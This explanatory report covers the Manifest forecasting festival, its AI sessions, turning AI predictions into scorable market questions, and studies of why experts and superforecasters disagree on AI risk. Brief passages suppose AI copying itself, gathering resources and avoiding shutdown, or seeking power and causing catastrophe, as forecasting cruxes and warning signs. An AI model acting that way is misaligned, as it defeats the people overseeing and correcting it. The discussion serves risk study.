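# AI forecasting and AI risk discussion at the Manifest festival

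## What is Manifest, and how much of it is about AI?

Manifest is a yearly festival about forecasting and prediction markets. It has been held four times since September 2023, always at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, California. Manifold, a company that runs a play-money prediction market, founded it. Several hundred people now attend, including traders, forecasters, economists, bloggers, start-up founders, and many people who work on artificial intelligence or worry about it. Besides forecasting, the programme has included wrestling, poker and embryo selection. Every year some sessions cover when advanced AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, or whether AI systems can predict the future better than people.

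### Markets, timelines and p(doom)

A prediction market is a place to trade contracts on future events. One question on Polymarket, one of the two best-known real-money markets, was whether the United States would acquire part of Greenland in 2026. A writer for The New Critic, a Substack magazine, found it listed second on the homepage a week before the 2026 Super Bowl. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 if the acquisition happens and nothing otherwise, and trades at 27 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects each contract to pay 40 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 10% sells, which pushes it down. Onlookers can then read the price as a rough probability, here 27%.

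Traders in such a market bet against one another. *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?* (Yoon, 2026) contrasts this with a bookmaker, which chooses its own odds and bets against its customers, whereas a prediction market only pairs traders with each other and settles their contracts. Each question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. For example, the criteria for a question about acquiring part of Greenland must settle in advance whether a long lease on a military base there counts. Vague questions about AI are much harder to settle. On Manifold, any user can write a question and open a market on it, and users bet with play money called mana.

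The AI sessions use some specialized terms. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most paid work as well as people do. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions vary and people often leave out the time limit, so two people's figures may not be comparable. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the term.

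### Organisers, venue and ties to AI safety

James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen started Manifold in December 2021, and all three have since left the company. The idea for the festival came from its venue, Lighthaven. In Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, one of the organisers recalls going to a blog readers' meetup there in May 2023, thinking that the venue would probably make a conference easy to put on, and writing to ask about it. Until a month before the first edition, the only staff were Chen and Saul Munn, a college freshman, who were both planning it in their spare time. By 2025, Manifund, Chen's organisation for funding early-stage projects, was co-hosting Manifest, with David Chee as head organiser and Chen as adviser.

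One of the programme's two sources is invitation. The organiser who wrote the *recipe* spent about 70% of his preparation time contacting people and pleading with them to come. He listed writers he read obsessively, then looked through his personal contacts for people who ought to meet each other, even if they knew nothing about forecasting. In the Bay Area in 2023, a list made this way was likely to bring in people from AI.

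Attendees supply the rest. Shortly before the festival, the organisers release a grid of rooms and time slots, and anyone attending can add a session to it. The same schedule therefore lists a chat with the statistician Nate Silver and an attendee's reading group. Chen's team had seen this work at an earlier event, Future Forum, and wanted something halfway between an effective altruism conference and a camp for people who know each other from the internet.

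The AI safety community is physically close to Manifest. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the Lighthaven campus where Manifest is held, also runs LessWrong, the web forum of the rationalist movement, whose members have argued about the dangers of AI for well over a decade. In 2024 and 2026, Lightcone held LessOnline, its festival for writers, on the weekend before Manifest, and offered a discount to anyone who bought tickets to both festivals and the "Summer Camp" between them. A visitor could therefore spend ten days on the campus with mostly the same people.

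Several Manifest speakers also work on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, took part in a debate in 2023, and the 2024 schedule listed an auction of his hat and tie on the last evening. It also listed Ben Mann of the AI company Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, and the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan.

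*Will I regret leaving Manifold?* (2024) lists AI timelines last among Chen's four reasons for leaving the company on 2 April 2024, two months before the second festival. The product had stopped changing much, and the users felt less and less like his people, with fewer "weird mechanism geeks" and more speculation of a kind he didn't enjoy. The company's growth targets didn't excite him. He had also come to think prediction markets were too weak a tool, because a yes-or-no question carries too little information to guide decisions, and Manifold's own staff did not let their markets guide what they did.

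ChatGPT came out about a year after the company started, and Chen watched his most talented friends change course while Manifold's plans stayed the same. He thought there was "not enough timeline left" to build a social network on the scale of Reddit or Twitter, and that AIs would probably end up doing most of the betting and forecasting. He moved to Manifund and kept working on Manifest. Short timelines were plainly one of his reasons for the move, but probably not the main one, since his other complaints would have stood without them.

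### 2023 and 2024

About 250 people attended the first Manifest, on 22–24 September 2023, and the median score across 152 feedback responses was 10 out of 10. The main news that weekend was that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates event contracts in the United States, had just refused to let the market Kalshi offer contracts on elections.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, covered the festival in his post *Mantic Monday 10/30/23* (2023). Most of his account concerns the CFTC, journalists' reluctance to cite markets, and the economist Robin Hanson's advice that prediction markets need a first paying niche, as steam engines had in pumping out coal mines. Hanson suggested hiring as that niche. Alexander mentions the AI forecasting talks by Isabel Juniewicz and Matthew Barnett in a single line, in a list of other sessions near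 the end. He thought the debate between Yudkowsky and the streamer Destiny was awful because the two couldn't find anything to disagree about and ended up debating the Food and Drug Administration, which neither knew well.

The second edition ran from 7 to 9 June 2024. James Grugett wrote in Manifold's *The Future of Prediction Markets*, the text for his talk on the first afternoon, that it was twice the size of the first, which would make about 500 people. The organisers had aimed for 500 to 700. The full schedule Manifest published for that year has about 210 entries, and 27 of them, roughly one in eight, have a title or description that makes AI the main subject.

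| Kind of session | Number | Examples from the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and other forecasts about AI | 6 | "Forecasting AI"; "What will March 2020 for AI look like?" |
| Risk from AI, and policy against it | 6 | "Debate: Pause AI, or Accelerate?"; "Why so much disagreement about AI risk?" |
| AI as forecaster | 8 | "Are Language Models on the Verge of Superhuman Forecasting?"; a workshop on building forecasting bots |
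| Other | 7 | "Automating the Law"; "AI & Game Design" |

Some sessions are borderline under this rule. The count excludes Cotra's fireside chat because it has no description and its title gives only her name, though AI very likely came up. It also excludes a talk on the prediction market that Anthropic runs for its own staff, because the talk was about the market. It includes a class on fiction writing that was billed as comparing human prose with the output of language models, though a stricter reader might exclude it. Deciding these cases differently would change the total by a few at most.

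Among talks and discussions alone, the share about AI was well above one in eight, because the schedule also lists fourteen rounds of the party game Blood on the Clocktower, seven entries for a poker tournament, and meals, yoga classes and slots for setting up rooms. On Saturday 8 June there was an AI session in every hour from ten in the morning to four in the afternoon, so attendees could spend the day on AI. Three of the 27 AI sessions were in Rat Park, the space that also held the opening and closing ceremonies.

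The largest group was already AI as forecaster, meaning language models that estimate the probability of future events, usually with search tools and special instructions. The attendee-run format also let the programme follow the news. Only days before the festival, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting superintelligence within the decade, and attendees held two sessions about it.

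A schedule doesn't show how many people attended each session or what they got out of it. Economist Writing Every Day's *Woodstock for Nerds* gives the highlights of an economist who led a session on prediction market research, and none of them is an AI talk. He chose Hanson on the weak demand for markets, the accuracy of play money in the 2022 midterm elections, the head of Substack on what readers pay for, and Kalshi's plans for paying interest. AI comes up at the end, as part of the atmosphere, when he cites a remark by the economist Scott Sumner about a similar conference at the same venue. Sumner had noticed a feeling there that the present world would soon end, followed by either a better one or human extinction.

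The 2024 guest list also caused a dispute. Critics objected to speakers they linked to eugenics and race science, and argued that an invitation endorses a speaker's way of thinking, though not necessarily every conclusion. The organisers replied that they invited accomplished people from other fields to exchange ideas, and that some of these guests held more reasonable views than their provocative headlines suggested.

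### 2025 and 2026

Manifest's *Schedule* for the third edition, on 6–8 June 2025, previews only 16 sessions. Four have AI in the title or are plainly about it. Alexander was to speak on forecasting transformative AI using the Book of Revelation, and Noam Brown of OpenAI on teaching language models to reason. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic and Ben Cohen of Substack had a session on how AI was changing hiring in tech. In the fourth, Nate Soares and Emmett Shear were to have a "fight about AI". Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to be fatal, and Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch.

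A quarter is twice the 2024 share, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the organisers chose these 16 to attract people and the preview leaves out nearly everything that attendees put on themselves. The preview does suggest that by 2025 the organisers thought AI would sell tickets. The guest list, which gave a probability that each person would come, suggests the same. The names at the top included Joe Carlsmith, then a senior researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee.

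By the 2026 festival, on 12–14 June, Kalshi and Polymarket had grown into large businesses. Since July 2024, sports had made up roughly 80% of trading on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket. Both companies had sponsored Manifest in 2025, but they were absent in 2026 and declined to comment on why. *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They’re Not Happy About It* (2026) draws on a WIRED reporter's weekend of asking attendees about the changes in the industry.

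Many were uneasy about sports betting. Dan Schwarz, who once launched Google's internal prediction market and now heads the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, called it "degenerate gambling" and the apps predatory. He said that perhaps in a perfect world the government would ban gambling on sports and leave the other markets alone. David Bensoussan, a trader with $1.6 million in profits, asked what sport had to do with informing the public. He and others would rather see markets on wars and clinical trials. A Kalshi spokesperson gave the standard answer, that customers trade with each other and the company doesn't win when they lose. That is true of how the exchange works, but it hardly addresses Schwarz's worry about addiction, because a person can lose rent money to another customer as easily as to a bookmaker.

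AI is mostly in the background of the WIRED report, which describes sessions on the odds of AI killing everyone alongside talks about markets and lessons on improving one's sex life. But in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander writes of the same weekend that "all eyes were on the AI superforecasters," meaning language models that their makers have adapted to forecast about as well as the best people. He notes that prediction markets had just become a multi-billion-dollar industry, but he can't remember whether anybody at the festival talked about it.

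The two accounts can be reconciled, because each writer found plenty of what interested him and neither counted sessions. The reporter had come to ask about sports betting, and he got blank stares when he mentioned Kalshi's new advertisement with the actor Timothée Chalamet, which roughly fits Alexander's memory. Alexander has written about AI for years and went looking for people who build forecasting systems. Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, appears in both pieces. The reporter quotes Schwarz on gambling, while Alexander tries the company's forecaster on a question about the common cold. Alexander gave the AI talks one line in his 2023 report and devoted his whole 2026 essay to AI. His two reports are the better guide to how the festival has changed, because they share an observer.

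## How do speakers turn claims about advanced AI into forecasts?

Manifest's schedule listed two sessions on Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, both on Saturday 8 June 2024. In the morning, Raj Thimmiah planned to lead a group reading and discussion. At nine in the evening, Shri Samson planned to rewrite the essay's claims as questions for Manifold or Metaculus, a site where forecasters submit probabilities and earn points instead of trading. His topics included superintelligence, the nationalisation of AI companies, a government "Manhattan Project" for AI, and a race between the United States and China.

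Both sites ended up with such questions, though it's unclear whether any came from Samson's session. Metaculus opened *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of seven questions, on 31 August.

### Scoring one claim from the essay

In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner predicts the size of the computer clusters that will train AI models. He starts from the cluster behind GPT-4 in 2022, which he puts at about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) and 10 megawatts. He assumes that training computation keeps growing by half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Over four years, that is a hundredfold increase, so the largest cluster of "~2026" should have about a million H100-equivalents, draw about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars.

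This is unusually specific for a claim about AI, and it still can't be scored as written. "~2026" could mean the start of the year, the end, or a little after. A cluster could be one site or several linked ones. Power could mean what the computing equipment draws, called IT power, or the whole site's consumption including cooling. The chips and the power might also pass their thresholds months apart. A usable question has to settle all this and say whose figures count, for example:

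> This question resolves YES if a single AI data centre campus has at least 1,000 megawatts of IT power in operation on or before 31 December 2026, according to estimates that Epoch AI publishes by 31 March 2027. Buildings on one campus count together. Planned capacity and linked campuses elsewhere do not count.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, put the record at 946 megawatts in June 2026, at the Colossus 2 site, and the figure was unchanged in its September ranking. Epoch projected that an Amazon site in New Carlisle would reach 1,037 megawatts on 19 October. As of early December, it is not clear whether that expansion opened on time, so the question is still open. YES looks much more likely than NO, because the threshold is only 6% above the June record and the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

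The answer would almost certainly have been YES in June if the criteria had counted power for cooling, as Aschenbrenner's figures do. Cooling a site of that size very likely takes more than the missing 54 megawatts. The criteria use IT power, which excludes cooling, because Epoch AI publishes it, so the question's threshold is slightly harder to meet than the prediction's. Counting chips leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI put the largest site at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May and projected 1.1 million at Colossus 2 for July. Aschenbrenner looks right, or very nearly right, on any reasonable reading.

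He did less well on revenue. He predicted that a big technology company would reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, naively assuming that revenue would keep doubling every six months. Harris (2026) had the AI model Claude check the essay's main claims in March for *How did Leopold do?*, and the best figure it found was $60 billion. A commenter replied that missing by less than a factor of two, with three months left, didn't seem bad.

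The published markets show how much can go wrong in the wording. Manifold's *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?* is carefully worded. It excludes the cost of the power plant, allows for depreciation, and requires that the computers be training one model. Traders put the probability at 83% in July 2025. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* concerns a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It stood at 40% in December 2024. The market resolves YES only if the government both moves at least 200 researchers to a secure location and spends a trillion dollars on computing before 2029.

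One trader objected that a trillion dollars was a very high bar, and the essay's dates support the objection. Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way by 2028 at the latest but put the trillion-dollar cluster at around 2030, so this market could resolve NO even if he is right about the project. A separate Manifold market, *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?*, covers the cluster claim. Another trader pointed out that such projects tend to be secret, so any NO resolution would be controversial.

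Claims about what AI can do are even harder to turn into forecasts. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) will mark "AGI 2027" wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by the start of 2028. The scorecard had not yet defined "meaningful" and asked readers for suggestions. On another Manifold market, about the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, a trader asked how the creator would judge whether AIs could "do everything taught by a CS degree". The creator decided to require an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a different claim, probably harder to meet, and someone still has to decide when a consensus exists.

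### Patel's COVID analogy and other talks

On Saturday afternoon, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed a vaguer question than any of these in *What will March 2020 for AI look like?* (Patel, 2024). In March 2020, chief executives, governments and the press all understood within weeks that COVID was the main thing happening in the world. Patel asked whether AI would have such a moment and what people should do before it. The recording is mostly a discussion with the audience.

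Patel thought the worst mistakes of the pandemic came early. The Centers for Disease Control insisted on making its own test and contaminated it, while the Food and Drug Administration stopped private labs from making theirs. One equivalent for AI would be failing to secure a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If China stole a model that could speed up AI research, American developers would feel they were in a race and had to skip safety precautions.

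Patel also tried out what he called an "edgy hypothesis" that pausing AI would be like China's zero-COVID policy, which he thought delayed the virus but did great harm. Research on aligning superintelligence would be like the vaccine, and everything else would matter little. An audience member answered that containment has worked against Ebola, and that leaders would have agreed to contain COVID too if it had killed half of those infected. Patel replied that no country gains by letting Ebola spread, whereas the first to build AGI might gain a great deal. People also roughly agree on Ebola's fatality rate, but not on p(doom). Someone, possibly the same person, then made a narrower case for having emergency powers ready without agreeing to a pause now, and Patel accepted that.

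The discussion of warning signs came closest to forecasting. One suggested sign was a sudden rise in the value of AI companies. Patel doubted it because financial markets had been slow to react to COVID. He thought a company whose models were improving very fast might keep them to itself, and outsiders might notice only that its researchers had gone quiet and that energy bills were up 20% across whole states. Several of these signs would make good forecasting questions if they had thresholds and dates, but nobody in the session supplied any.

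When asked for his own view, Patel gave no date or probability. He didn't find the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "that convincing", and he expected such a process to take more than a year to produce superhuman intelligence. He also raised a story by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI for decades and lose control without any emergency. An attendee called Kyle disputed the whole premise, arguing that base rates help when there is a track record, but that a single event that was similar in some ways isn't one. That seems right. The pandemic can suggest questions to ask about AI, but it is little help in estimating probabilities.

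Ajeya Cotra's work is much more quantitative. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Daniel Filan interviewed her about her "biological anchors" model. It uses comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimates when somebody could afford it. Filan also hosted her at Manifest in 2024, but the schedule gives only a title for their chat, so it's unclear whether they discussed the model again. There is even less information about the 2023 talks by Matthew Barnett and Isabel Juniewicz, as Astral Codex Ten mentions that they were about AI forecasting but gives no titles.

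Scott Alexander's 2025 session, "Forecasting Transformative AI Using The Book Of Revelation", was a joke. He later published a lightly edited text on Astral Codex Ten as *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025). In it, he argues that the Beast must be Anthropic because the Beast has seven heads and Anthropic has seven co-founders. He then claims that all seven have blasphemous names and calculates that, if 1% of people have such a name, the chance of a coincidence is one in a hundred trillion.

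The calculation is absurd because he picks each interpretation after seeing what it will fit. He tries chief executives and presidents for the seven heads before settling on co-founders. Serious AI forecasts can go wrong in the same way if people decide what "AGI" or "a meaningful fraction" meant after they know what happened. The main protection is to write the criteria first.

### Forecasting with functions

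Even a well-written question usually includes an arbitrary date. A trader who puts 40% on a Manhattan Project before 2029 has given no forecast for 2028 or 2032. Ozzie Gooen, who works on Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, had three sessions on the 2024 schedule about letting forecasters submit functions instead. A function here is a short program that takes in a date or other conditions and returns a probability or a range. One of his examples was the chance that the government nationalises OpenAI, for any time in the next 20 years.

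Suppose a forecaster thinks the government has a 2% chance of taking over the company in each year that it hasn't already done so. The probability that it has happened within *t* years is then 1 − 0.98^*t*, which gives about 10% after five years, 18% after ten and 33% after twenty. If the takeover happened in the eighth year, a scorer could compare the function's value for each year with the right answer, which would be 0 for the first seven years and 1 from then on. The average squared gap between the two, known as the Brier score, would measure how accurate the whole function was.

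A function like this also can't give a lower chance for 2035 than for 2030, which people answering separate questions sometimes do. Gooen also wanted forecasts to depend on a list of other factors. That would be useful for planning, but most combinations of factors never occur, so nobody could score the forecasts for them. Forecasters would also need to know how to program, and somebody would still have to define nationalisation.

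### Forecasts for safety decisions

Ben Mann's talk was about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is meant to work even if people disagree about AI timelines. The policy defines AI Safety Levels, each of which ties certain dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. In the 2024 version, the company committed to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. According to the talk's description, Mann would also explain how the company's tests inform predictions about AI timelines. An attendee's notes on kb.iter.ca (2024) confirm that he covered the safety levels but add little else.

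Anthropic has since changed the policy considerably. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a statement The Next Web reported that November. The policy now also has a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress, which applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In this case a forecast did trigger part of a safety policy, though it was the company's forecast about itself.

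Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, addressed a weakness in any policy of this kind. He says in his description that it's hard to predict from test scores what an AI agent will do in the world, and that forecasters could help. For instance, a model might answer nearly every exam question about growing viruses. Whether that makes an attack more likely depends on whether a beginner with the model gets further in a real laboratory than one without it, how many people would try, and what else would stop them. Each of these could be a forecasting question, and experiments could answer the first.

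Keri Warr was scheduled to describe how she built a prediction market for Anthropic's staff. The principles she listed were simplicity, a focus on decision-makers, and a balance between collaboration and competition. According to notes on kb.iter.ca, she warned against too much gamification because it could distract people from important work. That worry is sensible for a company market, where a trader's time is worth more than any prize. Neither the session description nor the notes mentions a decision that the market changed.

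### Why a market on extinction misprices the risk

Some Manifold users have tried to trade directly on the worst outcome. *AI Doom Markets* lists several such markets, including "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", where the leading answer was a slow squeeze on resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to resolve the market. Using real money adds a further problem that better wording can't fix.

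Suppose a YES contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone within four years, and a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't. YES is worthless to anyone who holds it to the end, whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%, because it pays only when nobody is alive to spend the money.

NO pays, but only after four years. At 5% interest, a dollar in four years is worth 1/1.05⁴ today, or about 82 cents. A trader who is certain of survival won't pay more than that for NO, because 82 cents in the bank would grow to the same dollar. The two contracts together always pay $1, so if NO trades at 82 cents, YES trades at 18. To push YES down to 1 cent, traders would have to buy NO at 99 cents and earn about a quarter of a percent a year.

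A trader who expects extinction has the same limit. If everyone dies, her savings are as worthless as her NO contract, so the risk of extinction doesn't affect her choice between them. YES can therefore stay near 18 cents whether traders think extinction is impossible or nearly certain. If the exchange paid full interest on stakes, as Kalshi has planned to do for its markets, traders would push YES towards zero whatever they believed, and the price still wouldn't show how likely they thought extinction was.

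One remedy is to ask about earlier warning signs, such as an AI copying itself out of a company's control or an accident that kills a thousand people. Traders would still be alive to collect their winnings, and the answers would come sooner. But someone still has to judge how much each sign raises the risk of extinction, and no market can test that judgement. If the danger comes from Patel's secretive company, there may also be no public sign in time.

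Another way to bet is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. In a four-year version without the inflation adjustment, the $200 is worth about $165 today at 5% interest, so the bet suits someone who wants to spend the $100 now and puts the risk above roughly 39%. Each person's choice shows little more than whether they put the risk above or below that figure. The sceptic also has to trust that the believer will have enough money left to repay him, even though she expects the world to end. If he asked for the $200 as security, she'd have less to spend than before the bet, which would defeat its purpose. And if she can borrow from a bank at 5%, she has no financial reason to take the bet.

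Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. Organisers can therefore award money or points without waiting for the event. This works well if careful thought is the best way to guess the other group's answer. But if both groups share a mistake, the method rewards it, and anyone who has spotted the mistake scores better by repeating it.

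### Has forecasting taken off?

These repairs are useful only if somebody uses the forecasts. On the same Saturday afternoon in 2024, Javier Prieto was scheduled to give a talk called "Forecasting has not taken off. What should we do about it?" Tereick (2024), in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, names him as one of two full-time staff on that funder's forecasting team. Prieto planned to review explanations for weak adoption and use live markets to estimate which remedies would help.

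The day before, James Grugett had given an optimistic answer to the same worry. He said that someone who cares about a question that won't attract traders can subsidise the market and in effect buy the information. He had put up 10,000 mana himself for a forecast of Manifold's daily users. Robin Hanson, however, thought the biggest question for researchers was why demand for prediction markets is so low, according to Economist Writing Every Day.

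By 2026 prediction markets had taken off, at least as businesses, but the complaint about their usefulness had grown sharper. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), by a trader who was once ranked first on Manifold for about a year, puts effective altruist spending on forecasting at close to $100 million and finds no clearly better decisions as a result. The trader argues that if forecasts were so valuable, most of the money would go to forecasting teams or to subsidies for important questions. Instead it has gone to platforms and tools such as Squiggle. This counts against Grugett's answer, because buyers of information could have subsidised markets for years and few have done so.

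Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that its work had informed some very important decisions, but that he couldn't make many of the details public. He also argued that forecasts of AI timelines already influence careers and funding, so it's worth making them more rigorous. He wrote that most forecasters so far seem to have substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities, with exceptions such as studies of how much AI helps people do a task, which is close to the gap Clymer described. When a commenter said that little of the reply would be left if AI were taken out, Rosenberg broadly agreed that funders should compare the institute's work with other spending on AI.

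The confidential cases may be as good as Rosenberg thinks, but outsiders can't check them, and the public evidence favors the critics. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* offers a more practical explanation than low demand. Many political decisions don't depend on who predicted best, and forecasters have taken little interest in how officials work. On this view, forecasting succeeds if it leads an official to write a better-reasoned memo, even if the advice stays the same.

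## Why do informed people disagree so much about AI risk?

Josh Rosenberg was scheduled to discuss one of the Forecasting Research Institute's most awkward findings at Manifest in 2024, two years before he defended the institute's record there. The session, "Why so much disagreement about AI risk?", was listed for Saturday 8 June in Rat Park, with Scott Alexander and Misha Glouberman, who runs events. According to Manifest's description, plenty of smart people seem quite certain that the risk is high, plenty seem quite certain that it is low, and two of the institute's projects had hardly changed anyone's views. The description doesn't offer an explanation, but Rosenberg and Alexander had already offered theirs in writing.

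### Four months of argument

The first of those projects, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded its 169 participants for persuading each other. Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results reverses these numbers, which must be a mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

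*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first forecast alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future and gave prizes for good written arguments.

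| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

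Much of the debate was about how an AI could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or, without any ill will, use up resources people need, and that it might only have to succeed once.

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 is only eight times as high. The 2030 ratio is shaky because few people have a feel for the difference between 0.0001% and 0.001%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that in a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters are probably much less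 prone to this, but the survey is a reason not to make too much of the smallest numbers.

Neither side changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence evenly. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when forecasting distant dates because they did not risk being embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

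The overestimate counts against the worried group's judgement. The other pattern is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human ability should be fairly calm about the next few years and alarmed about later decades.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Alexander's explanation was more charitable. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote him in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as suggesting that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". He thought this might include some of the AI experts, if those experts made robot arms. He also thought that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb the topic while discussing a dozen other questions.

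Participants' complaints about the format fit this. One recalled a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week and arrived after the participant had forgotten the question. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) takes up the same idea as *Roots of Disagreement*. It surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so unfamiliarity may not be why the others are less concerned.

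The institute's second project gave Alexander's idea a better test. In April and May 2023, 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks on that topic alone, reading background material and discussing it online and on video calls. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

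At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and only part of that small change came from argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

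So a lack of time probably isn't the main explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the institute's account of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The institute had also picked participants because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than most informed people.

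### Why the next few years may not settle it

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which here meant questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and change somebody's estimate for 2100. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of sceptic and concerned participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

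It's so little partly because a consistent forecaster's estimate today already equals the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25% thinks YES and NO are equally likely, and would move to 30% after YES and 20% after NO. A sceptic who gives YES only a 10% chance expects her to end up at 21% on average, so he expects the gap between them to narrow. If he also gave YES a 50% chance, he would expect her to stay at 25% on average.

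Learning the answer to a question can therefore be expected to bring two people's views closer only if they predicted different answers. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments but still disagreed about the risk of extinction.

The groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about whether lethal new technologies would appear or an AI would seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of AI progress are often debated, but they were weak cruxes. A highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would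 point to surprising new information, but some people may just follow their friends.

The two groups' forecasts are much closer over longer periods. Both gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within a thousand years. They differed most about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

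This agreement is weaker than it looks because the thousand-year question changed the outcomes as well as the deadline. A sceptic could reach 30% by expecting a miserable future in which humanity survives. Still, many sceptics found their own estimates worrying. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

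### Which outcome needs the explanation?

The two groups in the 2023 project disagreed most deeply about which assumptions to start from. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard. The concerned group started from past arrivals of a more intelligent species, such as when humans reached most continents and many large mammals died out. This group also trusted arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

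Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar cites, shows how such an argument works. He gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act with advanced abilities. He then gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that looked attractive on the surface, and a 65% chance that some of the unsafe ones would seek power and do enormous damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%. He put the chance of existential catastrophe lower, at 5%.

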